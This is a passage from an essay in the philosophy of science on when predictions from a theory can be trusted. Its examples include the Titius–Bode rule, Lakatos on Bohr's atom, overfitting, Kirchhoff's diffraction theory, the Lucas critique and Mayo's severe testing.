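| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.55 | +5% |
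| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |

Titius noticed that the place at 2.8 was empty. MacTutor's *The Missing Planet*, part of an online history of mathematics, quotes his argument that "the Lord Architect" would not have left it empty. Titius suggested that undiscovered moons of Mars occupied it, and Bode later proposed a planet instead. Neither gave any other reason for the rule.

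In 1781, William Herschel came across Uranus while examining double stars. For n = 6 the rule gives 0.4 + 0.3 × 64 = 19.6, and the planet's average distance is about 19.2. According to MacTutor, many astronomers who had thought the rule was a coincidence now believed in it. One of them, Franz Xaver von Zach, calculated an orbit for the missing planet and left it with colleagues in sealed envelopes. In 1800 he set up a society of 24 astronomers to search for it. Giuseppe Piazzi, in Palermo, found Ceres on 1 January 1801 while working on a star catalogue, before von Zach's invitation reached him. For n = 3 the rule gives 0.4 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.8, and Ceres is at about 2.77.

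Both predictions were novel, because Titius wrote down the rule before either body was known and neither discoverer was using it. Vickers includes the rule in his list of twenty cases.

At the end of 1801, the rule had two successes and no failures, so its prediction for the next planet, 0.4 + 0.3 × 128 = 38.8, was a reasonable first guess. A formula associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of another success after s successes in N trials as (s + 1) / (N + 2), assuming that every success rate was equally likely beforehand and that the next trial is like the earlier ones. Two successes in two trials give 3/4, so even an astronomer who took the record at face value should have allowed one chance in four that the rule would fail.

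The two successes were not equally relevant either. Uranus lay beyond the known planets, as the next planet would, but Ceres lay between two of them, and its distance was easier to guess. Johannes Kepler had already imagined a planet in that gap in the 1590s. Anyone who assumed that distances grew by a constant factor from Mars to the missing planet to Jupiter would have put it at √(1.52 × 5.2), or 2.81, without using the rule. That leaves only Uranus as a test of predictions beyond the known planets, and one success in one trial gives 2/3.

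Mercury was another warning. If the term 0.3 × 2^n really describes how planets are spaced, the rule should also work going inwards from Venus, but there are no planets at the distances it gives, which are 0.55 for n = −1, 0.475 for n = −2, and so on without end. Titius had avoided the problem by treating Mercury as an exception.

In 1801 the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel wrote a dissertation on the planets' orbits. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel* (2019), he took a different series of numbers from Plato and showed that it matched the known planets too, but with nothing at 2.8. He was arguing that arbitrary series are unreliable guides to new planets. The library's note on Bode similarly remarks that it is not hard to find a series that fits six numbers. Ceres counted against Hegel's series and for Titius's, so an instrumentalist could say that the record had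 decided between the two. But it had not decided among the countless other series that would fit all eight bodies known by then and give different positions for the ninth.

In March 1802, Wilhelm Olbers found a second small body, Pallas, at about the same distance as Ceres. This was a further problem because the rule had room for only one planet there. Astronomers continued to take the rule seriously until the discovery of Neptune. Austin Community College's *The Titius-Bode "Law"* lists Neptune's distance from the sun as 30.11 times the earth's, so the rule was wrong by almost nine times the earth's distance.

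### Which new cases are like the old ones?

The main objection to this view is that a record doesn't show which new cases resemble the old ones. Neptune seemed to be the same kind of case as Uranus, since it was the next planet out and called for one more doubling. Newcastle in 1853 seemed to be another town with high and low districts. In both cases, people could have checked the whole record and found no reason for caution.

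Instrumentalists can reply that people should keep a separate record for each kind of case. Friedman thought that a theory includes a statement of where its formula works, and that scientists revise this statement as they gain experience. The falling-body formula has a good record for compact balls dropped from roofs and a bad one for feathers. He also warned that a theory that predicts firms' prices well may not predict whether a court will find evidence that they conspired. Keeping separate records works well for Ptolemy's theory, which was reliable on directions but not on the moon's size.

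But dividing a record makes each part shorter, as happened with Uranus and Ceres. People also often learn where to divide it only after a prediction fails. Such a failure does little harm when someone is dropping balls off a roof, but a great deal in an epidemic. The problem is worse when people act on a prediction and thereby change the behaviour behind the record, a concern the economist Robert Lucas later raised about economic policy.

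A second reply is that a mechanism should also be trusted only as far as its record supports. Someone who says that Newcastle was a different case because of its water is relying on Snow's theory, which deserves trust only because of what it has got right. Believers in miasma also used a mechanism to judge which cases were alike, and they therefore expected better drainage to protect Hull.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that people can do without mechanisms. Snow's theory had been tested in places such as the Water Lanes in York, where cholera came and went with the water supply. Because the theory was about water, that evidence was relevant to Newcastle before anyone there fell ill, but it had no bearing on a bare formula about height. Similarly, the Titius–Bode rule included no account of how planets form, so little besides more bodies orbiting the sun could have counted for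 or against it.

### Using a record

On this view, one should list the predictions people made from the theory before they knew the results, including the failures, and sort them by kind of case. If the new case belongs to a kind with a long record, one should expect about the same accuracy as before, even if the mechanism has since been refuted. If it belongs to a new kind, the prediction is only a guess, and it's worth running an inexpensive test before relying on it.

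The elevation law had done well across London in 1849, so the official of 1866 could reasonably use it to predict which London districts would need doctors. By then the record also included Newcastle, which was a reason not to rely on the law in a town that had changed its water supply. But an official in Newcastle in the summer of 1853 had only the earlier successes to go on, so on this view that official would have had no particular reason to worry about the water.

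## Third view: trust a research programme while it goes on predicting new facts

When a prediction fails, scientists usually change part of the theory rather than abandon it. A record of successes and failures doesn't show whether these changes improve the theory or only hide its mistakes.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of related theories, which he called a research programme, instead of one theory at a time. His main question in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, whose central essay was first published in 1970, was whether a programme goes on predicting new facts.

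The theories in a programme share a hard core, a set of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme these are his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Astronomers can't work out where to look for a planet from these laws alone. They also need assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are, and how the atmosphere bends light on its way to the telescope. Lakatos called these assumptions the protective belt, because supporters change them when a prediction fails and leave the core alone. Newton did this himself. In 1694 he visited John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, whose observations of the moon disagreed with Newton's theory, and explained how to correct them.

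Supporters can always find something in the belt to change, so no failed prediction forces them to give up the core. Lakatos therefore looked at what each change adds. Suppose that a series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on shares a core, and that each new theory keeps what the previous one got right while dealing with one of its failures. Then:

- The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory also predicts some new fact, which people had no reason to expect before.
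- It is empirically progressive if some of these predictions turn out to be true.
- It is progressive if it is both, and degenerating if it isn't.

Lakatos required each change to a programme to predict something new, but only some of these predictions have to come true, every now and then. He also excluded trivial predictions. Going from "this swan is white" to "all swans are white" does not count as progress, because it predicts only more white swans. He admitted that, under his definitions, adding an unrelated claim that happened to be true would count as progress, and that he needed a further requirement that the additions belong together.

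### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had drifted off the path that astronomers calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of the place Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier and Adams had both started from the distance given by the Titius–Bode rule, which was much too large, but they also made the planet too heavy, and the two errors partly cancelled.

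In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly round the sun, and the pull of the known planets explained all but about 38 arcseconds of this motion per century, which later astronomers corrected to 43. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing a small planet cross the sun. Astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, including during eclipses, but never confirmed that it existed.

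Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan each kept Newton's laws and predicted a new body. By Lakatos's definitions, both were therefore theoretically progressive, and neither was better than the other until astronomers looked for the planets. Only the discovery of Neptune made the programme empirically progressive. The success of 1846 did not guarantee that the next prediction would succeed, even though Le Verrier made both by the same method.

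Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's laws even though the laws mispredicted Mercury's orbit. He held that a failed prediction refutes a theory only when a rival theory explains the failure along with the old theory's successes, and also predicts something new that turns out to be true. Nobody had such a theory until Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. In the meantime, anyone who needed to know Mercury's position could add the missing arcseconds to the Newtonian prediction.

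### Bohr's atom

Lakatos's most relevant example is the theory that Sommerfeld extended to derive his formula. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a tiny nucleus with electrons going round it like planets. According to the accepted theory of electricity and magnetism, which came from Maxwell and Hendrik Lorentz, such an atom can't last. An electron moving in a circle is accelerating, and an accelerating charge loses energy by giving off light, so the electron should spiral into the nucleus in about a hundred-billionth of a second.

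In 1913 Bohr decided to set this problem aside. He assumed that:

1. An electron can circle the nucleus in certain orbits without giving off light.
2. Ordinary mechanics applies to an electron in one of these orbits, but not to its jumps between them.
3. When an electron drops to a lower orbit, the atom gives off light of frequency ν, where hν is the energy it loses.
4. In the allowed orbits, the electron's angular momentum is a whole multiple of h/2π.

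The rest takes a few lines. Suppose an electron of mass m and charge e moves at speed v in a circle of radius r, around a nucleus with Z protons. The electric attraction has to supply the force that keeps it in the circle, so, in the units physicists then used,

Ze² / r² = mv² / r

The fourth assumption adds that

mvr = nh / 2π,  where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on

Solving the two equations for r and v, and adding up the electron's kinetic and potential energy, gives

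Eₙ = −2π²mZ²e⁴ / (n²h²)

The wavelength λ of the light from a drop between orbits n₂ and n₁ then follows from the third assumption:

1/λ = RZ² × (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²),  with R = 2π²me⁴ / (h³c)

For hydrogen with n₁ = 2, this is the formula Johann Balmer found in 1885 by fitting numbers to the lines. Bohr deserves little credit for that part, since Vickers notes that he had arranged his assumptions to give Balmer's formula. More impressively, Bohr calculated R, which physicists had only been able to measure, from the mass and charge of the electron and Planck's constant, and came within 1 per cent of its measured value. The theory also predicted further series of lines for other values of n₁, and Lakatos lists three that experimenters found in 1914, 1922 and 1924.

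### The helium lines

One set of spectral lines seemed to refute Bohr's theory. Edward Pickering had seen them in 1896 in light from the star ζ Puppis, and Alfred Fowler later produced them in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. Fowler thought they came from hydrogen because they fitted Balmer's formula if n₂ could take values such as 2½ and 3½, but Bohr's theory allows only whole numbers.

Bohr replied that the lines came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. For such an atom Z is 2, so the lines that end at n₁ = 4 obey

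1/λ = 4R × (1/4² − 1/n²) = R × (1/2² − 1/(n/2)²)

and odd values of n produce the halves. He predicted that the lines would also appear in a mixture of helium and chlorine, with no hydrogen present. An experimenter named Evans tried it that year, and Bohr was right.

Fowler accepted this but raised another objection. According to Bohr's formula, 1/λ should be exactly 4 times as large for ionised helium as for hydrogen when n₁ and n₂ are the same. Fowler's measurements gave 4.0016. The difference is only 4 parts in 10,000, but spectroscopists could measure wavelengths much more precisely than that.

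Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as if it stood still. In fact it also moves a little, because the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of gravity. The correct calculation replaces m with the reduced mass, m / (1 + m/M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus weighs about 1,836 times as much as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times as much. The ratio therefore becomes

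4 × (1 + 1/1836) / (1 + 1/7294) = 4.0016

Fowler's objection prompted the correction, but didn't supply any of the numbers in it. The correction is the standard one for two bodies that orbit each other, and physicists had measured the masses in other experiments. If the ratio had been 4.0030, Bohr could not have matched it.

### Working on a theory that cannot be true

By the end of 1913 Bohr had a successful theory that nobody could fully believe, because it used the electric attraction from Maxwell and Lorentz's theory but contradicted what that theory implies about light. Lakatos called it a programme "progressing on inconsistent foundations" and thought physicists were right to work on it.

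Physicists got definite answers from Bohr's inconsistent theory because they never used its contradictory assumptions together. Bohr's second assumption sets out where ordinary mechanics applies and where it doesn't, and physicists followed that division. They therefore avoided the usual objection to an inconsistent theory, that it makes no definite predictions because anything follows from a contradiction. Karl Popper, whose philosophy Lakatos was revising, made this objection.

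Physicists working on Bohr's programme also had a plan for what to try next, which Lakatos called the programme's positive heuristic. Newton had begun with a single planet, treated as a point, circling a fixed sun. He then let the sun move, added more planets, gave them size, and let them pull on one another. He knew that each early version was false, and he knew roughly how he would replace it. Bohr's programme went from circular electron orbits around a fixed nucleus to a moving nucleus and then to elliptical orbits. Schindler, in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, suggests that Lakatos's vague idea becomes clearer if the plan consists of removing simplifications that scientists knew they had made.

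Waiting for consistent foundations also had drawbacks. Max Planck, who introduced the quantum in 1900, spent years trying to fit it into the older physics and failed. Lakatos still wrote that "if science aims at truth, it must aim at consistency", and thought that physicists should treat the contradiction as an unsolved problem while they carried on.

This is a good argument for working on Bohr's theory, but it doesn't show that the theory's next prediction would be right. In 1913 Bohr also described the ordinary helium atom, with two electrons on opposite sides of the same circle. That model overestimates the energy needed to remove one of the electrons by about 18 per cent, even though the same programme was right to five figures about ionised helium, which has one electron fewer.

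### How the programme ran out

In the early 1920s physicists increasingly changed the theory after the facts were known. The theory of light from two-atom molecules made the energy of rotation depend on m², where m is now a whole number. This disagreed with the measurements, so physicists replaced m² with m(m + 1), which fitted. In 1924 Alfred Landé introduced a special rule to deal with certain double lines in the spectra of metals such as sodium. In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit explained these lines by supposing that the electron spins, but they noted in their paper that the electron's surface would have to move faster than light.

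Meanwhile Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1924 that electrons behave like waves. His theory predicted a new fact, which Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer confirmed in 1927 when they found that electrons bouncing off a nickel crystal form a wave-like pattern. The wave theory also explained rules that Bohr's followers had adopted only because they worked, and it soon replaced Bohr's programme.

But some of those late changes turned out to be right. Wave mechanics also gives m(m + 1), and physicists still use electron spin, though they no longer picture a rotating ball. Someone who ignored both changes in 1925 because the programme was degenerating would have made worse predictions.

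Lakatos also relied on hindsight when he described the programme. He wrote that Bohr planned from the start to include the electron's spin, then admitted in a footnote that Bohr accepted spin only in 1926. He defended the claim by saying that spin fits naturally into the original outline. But nobody in 1913 could have used a plan that Lakatos completed afterwards. Schindler likewise concludes that removing known simplifications does not explain how the programme developed.

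### Why prediction might count for more

A theory implies the same facts whether scientists discovered them before or after devising it. So it isn't obvious why a predicted fact should support the theory more than an accommodated one, which scientists designed the theory to fit.

At first, Lakatos counted a fact as new only if nobody yet knew it. This excluded Mercury's 43 arcseconds, which Einstein derived from general relativity more than fifty years after Le Verrier reported the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) reports that Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed also counting a known fact if scientists had not designed the programme's core to explain it, and that Lakatos agreed. John Worrall later argued, in Schindler's summary, that someone who uses a fact to build a theory can make sure that the theory implies it. The fact then never had a chance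 to count against the theory, so it shouldn't count in its favour.

In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds would follow if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He had chosen the final digits to produce that figure, so the match was no evidence for them. His law also implied an extra motion in the moon's orbit, which Ernest Brown's calculations had ruled out by 1903. Einstein also knew the figure he needed, and he rejected an earlier version of his theory partly because it gave only 18 arcseconds. But the equations that replaced it contain no number that he could have adjusted to fit Mercury.

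On this test, the ratio 4.0016 supports Bohr's theory even though Fowler measured it before Bohr calculated it. The molecular measurements give much less support to m(m + 1), because physicists chose that expression to fit them.

### Six points and a seventh

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a different reason in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). Measurements contain random errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit those errors along with the underlying pattern, which statisticians call overfitting.

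Suppose that someone measures y at x = 1 to 6, and that two people fit the results. One uses a straight line, y = a + bx, which has two parameters. The other uses

y = a + bx + cx² + dx³ + ex⁴ + fx⁵

which has six, and can therefore pass exactly through any six such points. The best straight line for the figures below is y = 2x. Afterwards a seventh measurement arrives.

| x | Measured y | Two-parameter line | Six-parameter curve |
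|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 11.9 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| 7 (new) | 14.1 | 14.0 | 18.2 |

On the first six points the curve is perfect and the line is slightly off everywhere. On the seventh, the line misses by 0.1 and the curve by 4.1. The curve goes wrong because its value at x = 7 is

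6y₆ − 15y₅ + 20y₄ − 15y₃ + 6y₂ − y₁

where y₁ to y₆ are the first six measurements. An error in the fourth measurement therefore grows twentyfold. If the true relation is a straight line and the errors are independent and of similar size, the curve's prediction will typically be off by about 30 times the error in a single measurement. For the line the figure is about 0.9. Between the measured points the curve does much better. At x = 3.5 it gives 6.91, where the line gives 7. Overfitting is most harmful in extrapolation.

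The person with the curve can now add a seventh parameter and fit all seven points exactly, but has no reason to expect the new curve to predict the eighth point any better than the old one predicted the seventh. Similarly, each new version of a theory in a degenerating programme accommodates the last failure but is no better at predicting the next case.

Hitchcock and Sober argue that a successful prediction, unlike a close fit to old data, is evidence that the theorist did not overfit, because a theory that follows the errors in old data will usually miss new data. They add that prediction loses this advantage if people can check for overfitting directly. For example, anyone who sees the two formulas above can count the parameters and prefer the line without waiting for the seventh point.

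This improves on the rule that facts used in building a theory never support it. The line was fitted to the six points too, yet they support it, because a straight line can pass close to six points only if they are nearly in a row. The strength of the support depends on how easily the theory could have fitted different results. We can judge this for a simple formula by counting its parameters. Judging it is much harder for a theory like Bohr's, because physicists chose among assumptions instead of adjusting numbers, and outsiders rarely know how many alternatives they tried. In such cases a successful prediction gives information that is hard to get otherwise.

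### When should anyone give up?

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that this standard does harm if it sets a time limit and has no effect if it doesn't. A time limit can end a programme that would have recovered. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's is about 35.5, and in 1860, after careful measurements, the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. In the twentieth century, physicists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. A rule that made scientists give up on a struggling programme after thirty years would have ended this one too early. Without a time limit, though, supporters can always say that their programme is about to recover.

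Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do about it. He held that scientists may stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit how badly it has done. It is "perfectly rational to play a risky game", he wrote, but not to deceive oneself about the risk. But he also advised journals to refuse these scientists' papers and foundations to refuse them money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no developed answer to Feyerabend in Lakatos's letters and describes the problem as still open.

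The missing time limit matters less than Feyerabend suggested. A foundation that funds several programmes doesn't need to set a date for ending any of them. It can give more money to those that have recently predicted new facts and less to the others, then review the split the following year. But this assumes that programmes that have done well recently are more likely to do well in future.

Lakatos's definitions don't justify this assumption, and an example from his own circle counts against it. In 1974 Peter Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos, argued that the environmental programme, which explained IQ differences between groups by their environments, was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Nobody has shown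 how often such judgements are right, though one reversal doesn't show that they are usually wrong.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan, who compiled the list of successful theories about things that don't exist, distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but may reasonably pursue another that is solving problems faster, even if it has solved fewer in total.

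In 1913 a physicist could spend the day working on Bohr's atom and still use Maxwell's theory to design a radio transmitter. This wasn't irrational, even though the two theories contradict each other, because working on a theory doesn't require believing it. This reading fits Lakatos's vocabulary, since he wrote in a footnote that to reject a programme means to stop working on it.

### Where to put the effort

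On this view, we can judge a research programme by the changes people have made to its theory since its predictions began to fail. For each change, we can ask which facts it predicted beyond the failure that prompted it, whether people had already used those facts to devise it, and whether the predictions came true. A programme whose recent changes do well on these tests deserves more research than a rival whose changes only account for past failures.

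This is a rule about where to put effort, and it would support belief only with a further principle connecting progress with truth. Lakatos told Popper that Popper's philosophy needed such a principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Lakatos's needs one just as much. The rule is also a poor guide to whether a particular prediction is reliable. Bohr's programme was advancing quickly in 1913, when it was wrong about ordinary helium. By 1925 the programme was degenerating, but Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen was as accurate as ever, so the formula's own record was a better guide than the state of the programme.

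By 1866 Snow's programme had made a new prediction. In 1854 two companies supplied water to neighbouring houses in south London, one from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage and the other from a cleaner stretch upstream. If cholera spread through water, the first company's customers should have suffered far more, although they lived at the same height and breathed the same air. Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among them, against 37 among the second company's customers. On this view, an official with money for research in 1866 should have spent it on tracing water supplies. But the official could not have used this view to decide whether to keep relying on the elevation law when choosing where to send doctors.

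## Fourth view: trust predictions only where the error makes no difference

A false assumption doesn't spoil every calculation that uses it. The ½ missing from Sommerfeld's quantum conditions didn't affect hydrogen's main energies, though it did affect the fine structure. On this view, a theory is reliable only for a certain quantity, in a certain range of conditions and to a certain accuracy, not as a whole. Someone who learns that part of a theory is false should ask how much a particular prediction depends on that part.

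### Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction

Light that passes through a small opening spreads out and forms bright and dark bands, an effect called diffraction. In 1882 Gustav Kirchhoff derived a formula that people still use to predict the pattern. In *Miraculous Success*, Saatsi and Vickers (2011) chose his theory as a test for realism because, even setting aside the ether, its assumptions about the light itself were badly wrong.

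Kirchhoff started from a mathematical theorem. Draw a closed surface around a point P. Anyone who knows the height of the wave, U, everywhere on that surface, and how fast U changes across it, ∂U/∂n, can calculate the wave at P. Kirchhoff's surface covered the opening, ran along the back of the screen, and closed in a huge sphere. He then assumed that:

1. In the opening, the wave is the same as if there were no screen.
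2. Just behind the screen, U and ∂U/∂n are both zero.
3. The distant sphere contributes nothing.

This leaves only the opening. For a point source of strength A and wavelength λ, the result is

U(P) = −(iA/2λ) × ∫ [e^(ik(r+s)) / rs] × (cos α + cos β) dS

The integral adds up a small wave from every point in the opening. Each point is a distance r from the source and s from P. Light arrives there at an angle α from the perpendicular and leaves at an angle β, and k is 2π/λ. As in Fresnel's theory, brightness is proportional to the square of the wave's height.

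The second assumption contradicts the rest. If U and ∂U/∂n are both zero along any stretch of the screen, the wave equation makes U zero everywhere, so no light gets through the opening. Henri Poincaré pointed out in 1892 that the formula, applied at the screen and the opening, doesn't give the values Kirchhoff assumed there.

The first assumption isn't even nearly true, which makes this harder to dismiss. The physicist Geoffrey Brooker used Maxwell's equations to calculate the wave in a long slit in a thin, perfectly conducting screen. When the light vibrates along the slit, its strength varies considerably across the opening, where Kirchhoff assumed it was constant. Yet Maxwell's equations give almost exactly the same pattern beyond the screen as Kirchhoff's theory does.

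Kirchhoff's derivation depended on these assumptions, so they were working posits. A physicist who believed everything the derivation depended on would have been wrong about the light in the opening.

### Why the error disappears

Brooker found that the difference between the assumed wave and the real one is close to a sine wave that repeats once every wavelength. Far from the slit, the light at angle β depends on

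∫ U(x) × e^(−2πi x sin β / λ) dx

where x is the position across the slit. This integral picks out the part of U that repeats every λ / sin β. A ripple that repeats every d therefore sends its light mainly towards the angle at which sin β = λ/d. When d equals λ, that angle is 90 degrees, so the light skims along the screen and misses the pattern.

Suppose the ripple is 30 per cent as high as the flat wave. In a slit ten wavelengths wide, it changes the height of the wave by less than 0.1 per cent halfway from the centre of the pattern to the first dark band. In a slit one wavelength wide, the change is 10 per cent. A ripple of the same height that repeated every five wavelengths would spoil the prediction even in the wide slit, because light about 2 per cent as bright as the centre would appear where the second dark band should be. The size of an error in an assumption is therefore a poor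 guide to the size of the error in the prediction.

This also explains where the theory fails. According to Saatsi and Vickers, it works only when the opening is several wavelengths wide and both the source and the viewing point are several wavelengths away from it. A one-millimetre hole is about 2,000 wavelengths of green light across, so ordinary optical experiments are well within this range.

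Brooker wrote that "Nature has been unusually kind to us". Saatsi and Vickers suggest that diffraction is unusually tolerant of error, because many different waves in the opening produce nearly the same pattern. They see no sign that the evidence for atoms or genes is tolerant of error in the same way. But they add that philosophers have studied only a handful of cases closely, so it is hard to tell how rare cases like Kirchhoff's are.

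### Showing that details are irrelevant

Sometimes people can show that a whole class of details makes no difference. In statistics, for example, suppose someone draws independent random numbers from a lopsided distribution with an average of zero, adds them in pairs, and divides each sum by √2. The spread stays the same, but the skewness, a standard measure of lopsidedness, shrinks by a factor of √2. After ten rounds, each result combines 1,024 numbers and the skewness is 1/32 of its original value. With more rounds, the distribution of the results approaches the normal curve, whatever the shape of the original distribution, as long as its variance is finite.

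The proof also requires the spread to be finite. In the Cauchy distribution, extreme values are so common that the average of a thousand numbers is as erratic as a single one. Someone who only hoped that averaging would remove the details wouldn't know to check that the spread is finite.

Physicists use a similar method, called renormalisation, on matter. They replace small regions with averages, rescale, repeat, and work out which details fade. Sethna, Dahmen and Perković, in *Random-Field Ising Models of Hysteresis*, applied it to the crackling noise in a magnet as the magnetic field around it slowly rises. The magnetisation changes in avalanches, in which one region flips and sets off its neighbours. In their model the magnet is a grid of cells that each point up (+1) or down (−1). A cell flips up when

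J × (sum of its neighbours) + H + h > 0

where J is the strength of the neighbours' pull, H is the outside field, and h is a random number fixed for each cell. Real magnets are much messier. But many different systems come to behave alike after repeated averaging, and physicists say that they belong to the same universality class. Near a critical point, members of a class share the exponent τ in the formula for how many avalanches have size S:

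D(S) ∝ S^(−τ)

Sethna and colleagues say that the formula doesn't apply to avalanches small enough for the grain of the material to matter, or to ones that span the whole sample, and that the model can't predict when or where the next avalanche will come. The model and its rivals predict the distribution of sizes rather well, but they get the course of events within an avalanche wrong. The mathematics shows that details are irrelevant within a class, but it doesn't show which of several candidate classes a real magnet belongs to. Finding that out may take careful experiments.

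Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that a very simple model can explain what real systems do even when it has little in common with them, provided we can show why the differences don't matter. One of their examples is a fluid made of identical particles that hop around a hexagonal grid and conserve momentum when they collide. On large scales it flows like a real fluid, so the size and shape of real molecules are irrelevant to the flow. The shape of the grid does matter, because a square grid has too few symmetries for the fluid to flow the same way in all directions.

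Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, objects that renormalisation alone can't supply the whole account Batterman and Rice ask for. That dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Someone who only wants to rely on a prediction just needs to know which details can change without affecting it.

Physicists call a theory effective when it works at one scale and absorbs what happens at smaller scales into a few measured constants. In 1934 Enrico Fermi explained beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, by supposing that all four particles meet at a single point. They don't. Another particle, the W, carries the force between them, and physicists at CERN found it in 1983. But the W is so heavy that the force has a tiny range, and at energy E Fermi's theory is off by a fraction of roughly

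(E / M)²

where M is about 80 billion electronvolts, the energy equivalent of the W's mass. Beta decay typically releases about a million electronvolts, so the error is less than one part in a billion. Physicists could also tell from Fermi's theory itself that it had to fail somewhere. It makes collisions more likely as the energy rises, and at a few hundred billion electronvolts the probabilities exceed one. They knew this long before anyone found the W.

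### The Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that, over nearly a century, British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Economists fitted similar curves to inflation and unemployment. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, note that the Phillips curve fitted well until the end of the 1960s. Governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

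Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, published in 1976, accepted that models containing such curves forecast well in the short term. He argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen if a government changed its policy. In his example, sellers see the price of their own goods at once but have to guess the general level of prices. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller partly mistakes the rise for extra demand for their own goods, and produces more. Output above its normal level, y, is then

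y = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here β measures how strongly sellers respond to a higher price for their goods relative to other goods, and θ is the share of a surprise price rise that they attribute to their own market.

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and inflation has varied around 2 per cent for years, so people expect 2 per cent. An economist who plots output against inflation will find a steady line, on which 4 per cent inflation goes with output 1 per cent above normal. Relying on this line, a government decides to hold inflation at 6 per cent, expecting output to stay 2 per cent above normal. Once people expect 6 per cent, the formula gives 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, so output returns to normal. The economist couldn't have detected this problem from the old data. In Lucas's example, even adding earlier inflation rates to the equation wouldn't improve the fit.

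A new policy can change the slope as well, because

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of prices in one market relative to others and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If the two are equal, θ is ½. If an erratic policy triples σ², θ falls to ¼, since sellers now attribute more of any price rise to inflation.

The 1970s are weak evidence of how much damage came from exploiting the old curve. American inflation reached 12 per cent in December 1974 and unemployment reached 9 per cent a month later, which is not what one would expect from the curve. But according to Goutsmedt and colleagues, Keynesian economists replied that this was mainly due to causes other than changes in policy and expectations. (Oil prices had roughly quadrupled the previous winter.) Forder also disputes the common story that Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented the curve in 1960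 as a stable relation that governments could exploit. Lucas's main point doesn't depend on this history, because his example shows how a relation can predict well until someone uses it.

### Invariance under intervention

The philosopher James Woodward offered a general way to describe this in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In his sense, an intervention on X is a change in X that can affect Y only through X. A relation between X and Y is invariant under that intervention if it still holds afterwards. A relation can be invariant under some interventions but not others. For example, the force needed to stretch a spring stays proportional to how far it stretches when someone pulls on it, unless they pull too hard.

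In Lucas's example, the line relating output to inflation is not invariant under a lasting rise in inflation, but β should be, because it depends on things like how well goods keep in storage. The elevation law fails the same kind of test. If a family in a low district had moved to Hampstead and kept drinking water from its old supply, the law would have predicted that the move made the family much safer, and Snow would have predicted that it didn't.

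People can discover such a relation without knowing the full mechanism. Snow never identified the cholera bacterium, but the link he found between dirty water and cholera still held when people's water supply changed.

### Weak and strong tests

The philosopher Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2019) that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted the claim had it been false. Her example in *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2018) is a plant that discharges water, which should average no more than about 150°F. Single readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 10/√100, or 1 degree.

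Suppose that the average of 100 readings is 152. If the true mean were 150, about 97 per cent of such averages would be lower than this, so the claim that the mean is above 150 has passed a severe test. The claim that it is above 153 has not passed one, because even if it were false and the true mean were exactly 153, 84 per cent of averages would be higher than 152. Mayo gives the second claim a severity of only 0.16. The table adds a version with four readings, whose average scatters by 5 degrees.

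| Readings | Average | Claim about the true mean | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 152 | above 150 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 152 | above 153 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 152 | above 150 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 151 | at most 150 | 0.16 |
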